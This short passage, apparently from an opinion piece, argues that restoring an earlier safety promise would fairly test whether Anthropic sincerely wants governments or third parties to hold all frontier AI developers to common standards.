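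Restoring the old promise would be the fairest test for Anthropic, because the company chose the condition itself. It says it can't follow its recommendations alone and wants governments or other third parties to hold every frontier developer to such standards. If rivals and a regulator agreed to a rule like that, a sincere racer would have no reason to refuse, while an opportunist would object to the details or ask for an exemption.
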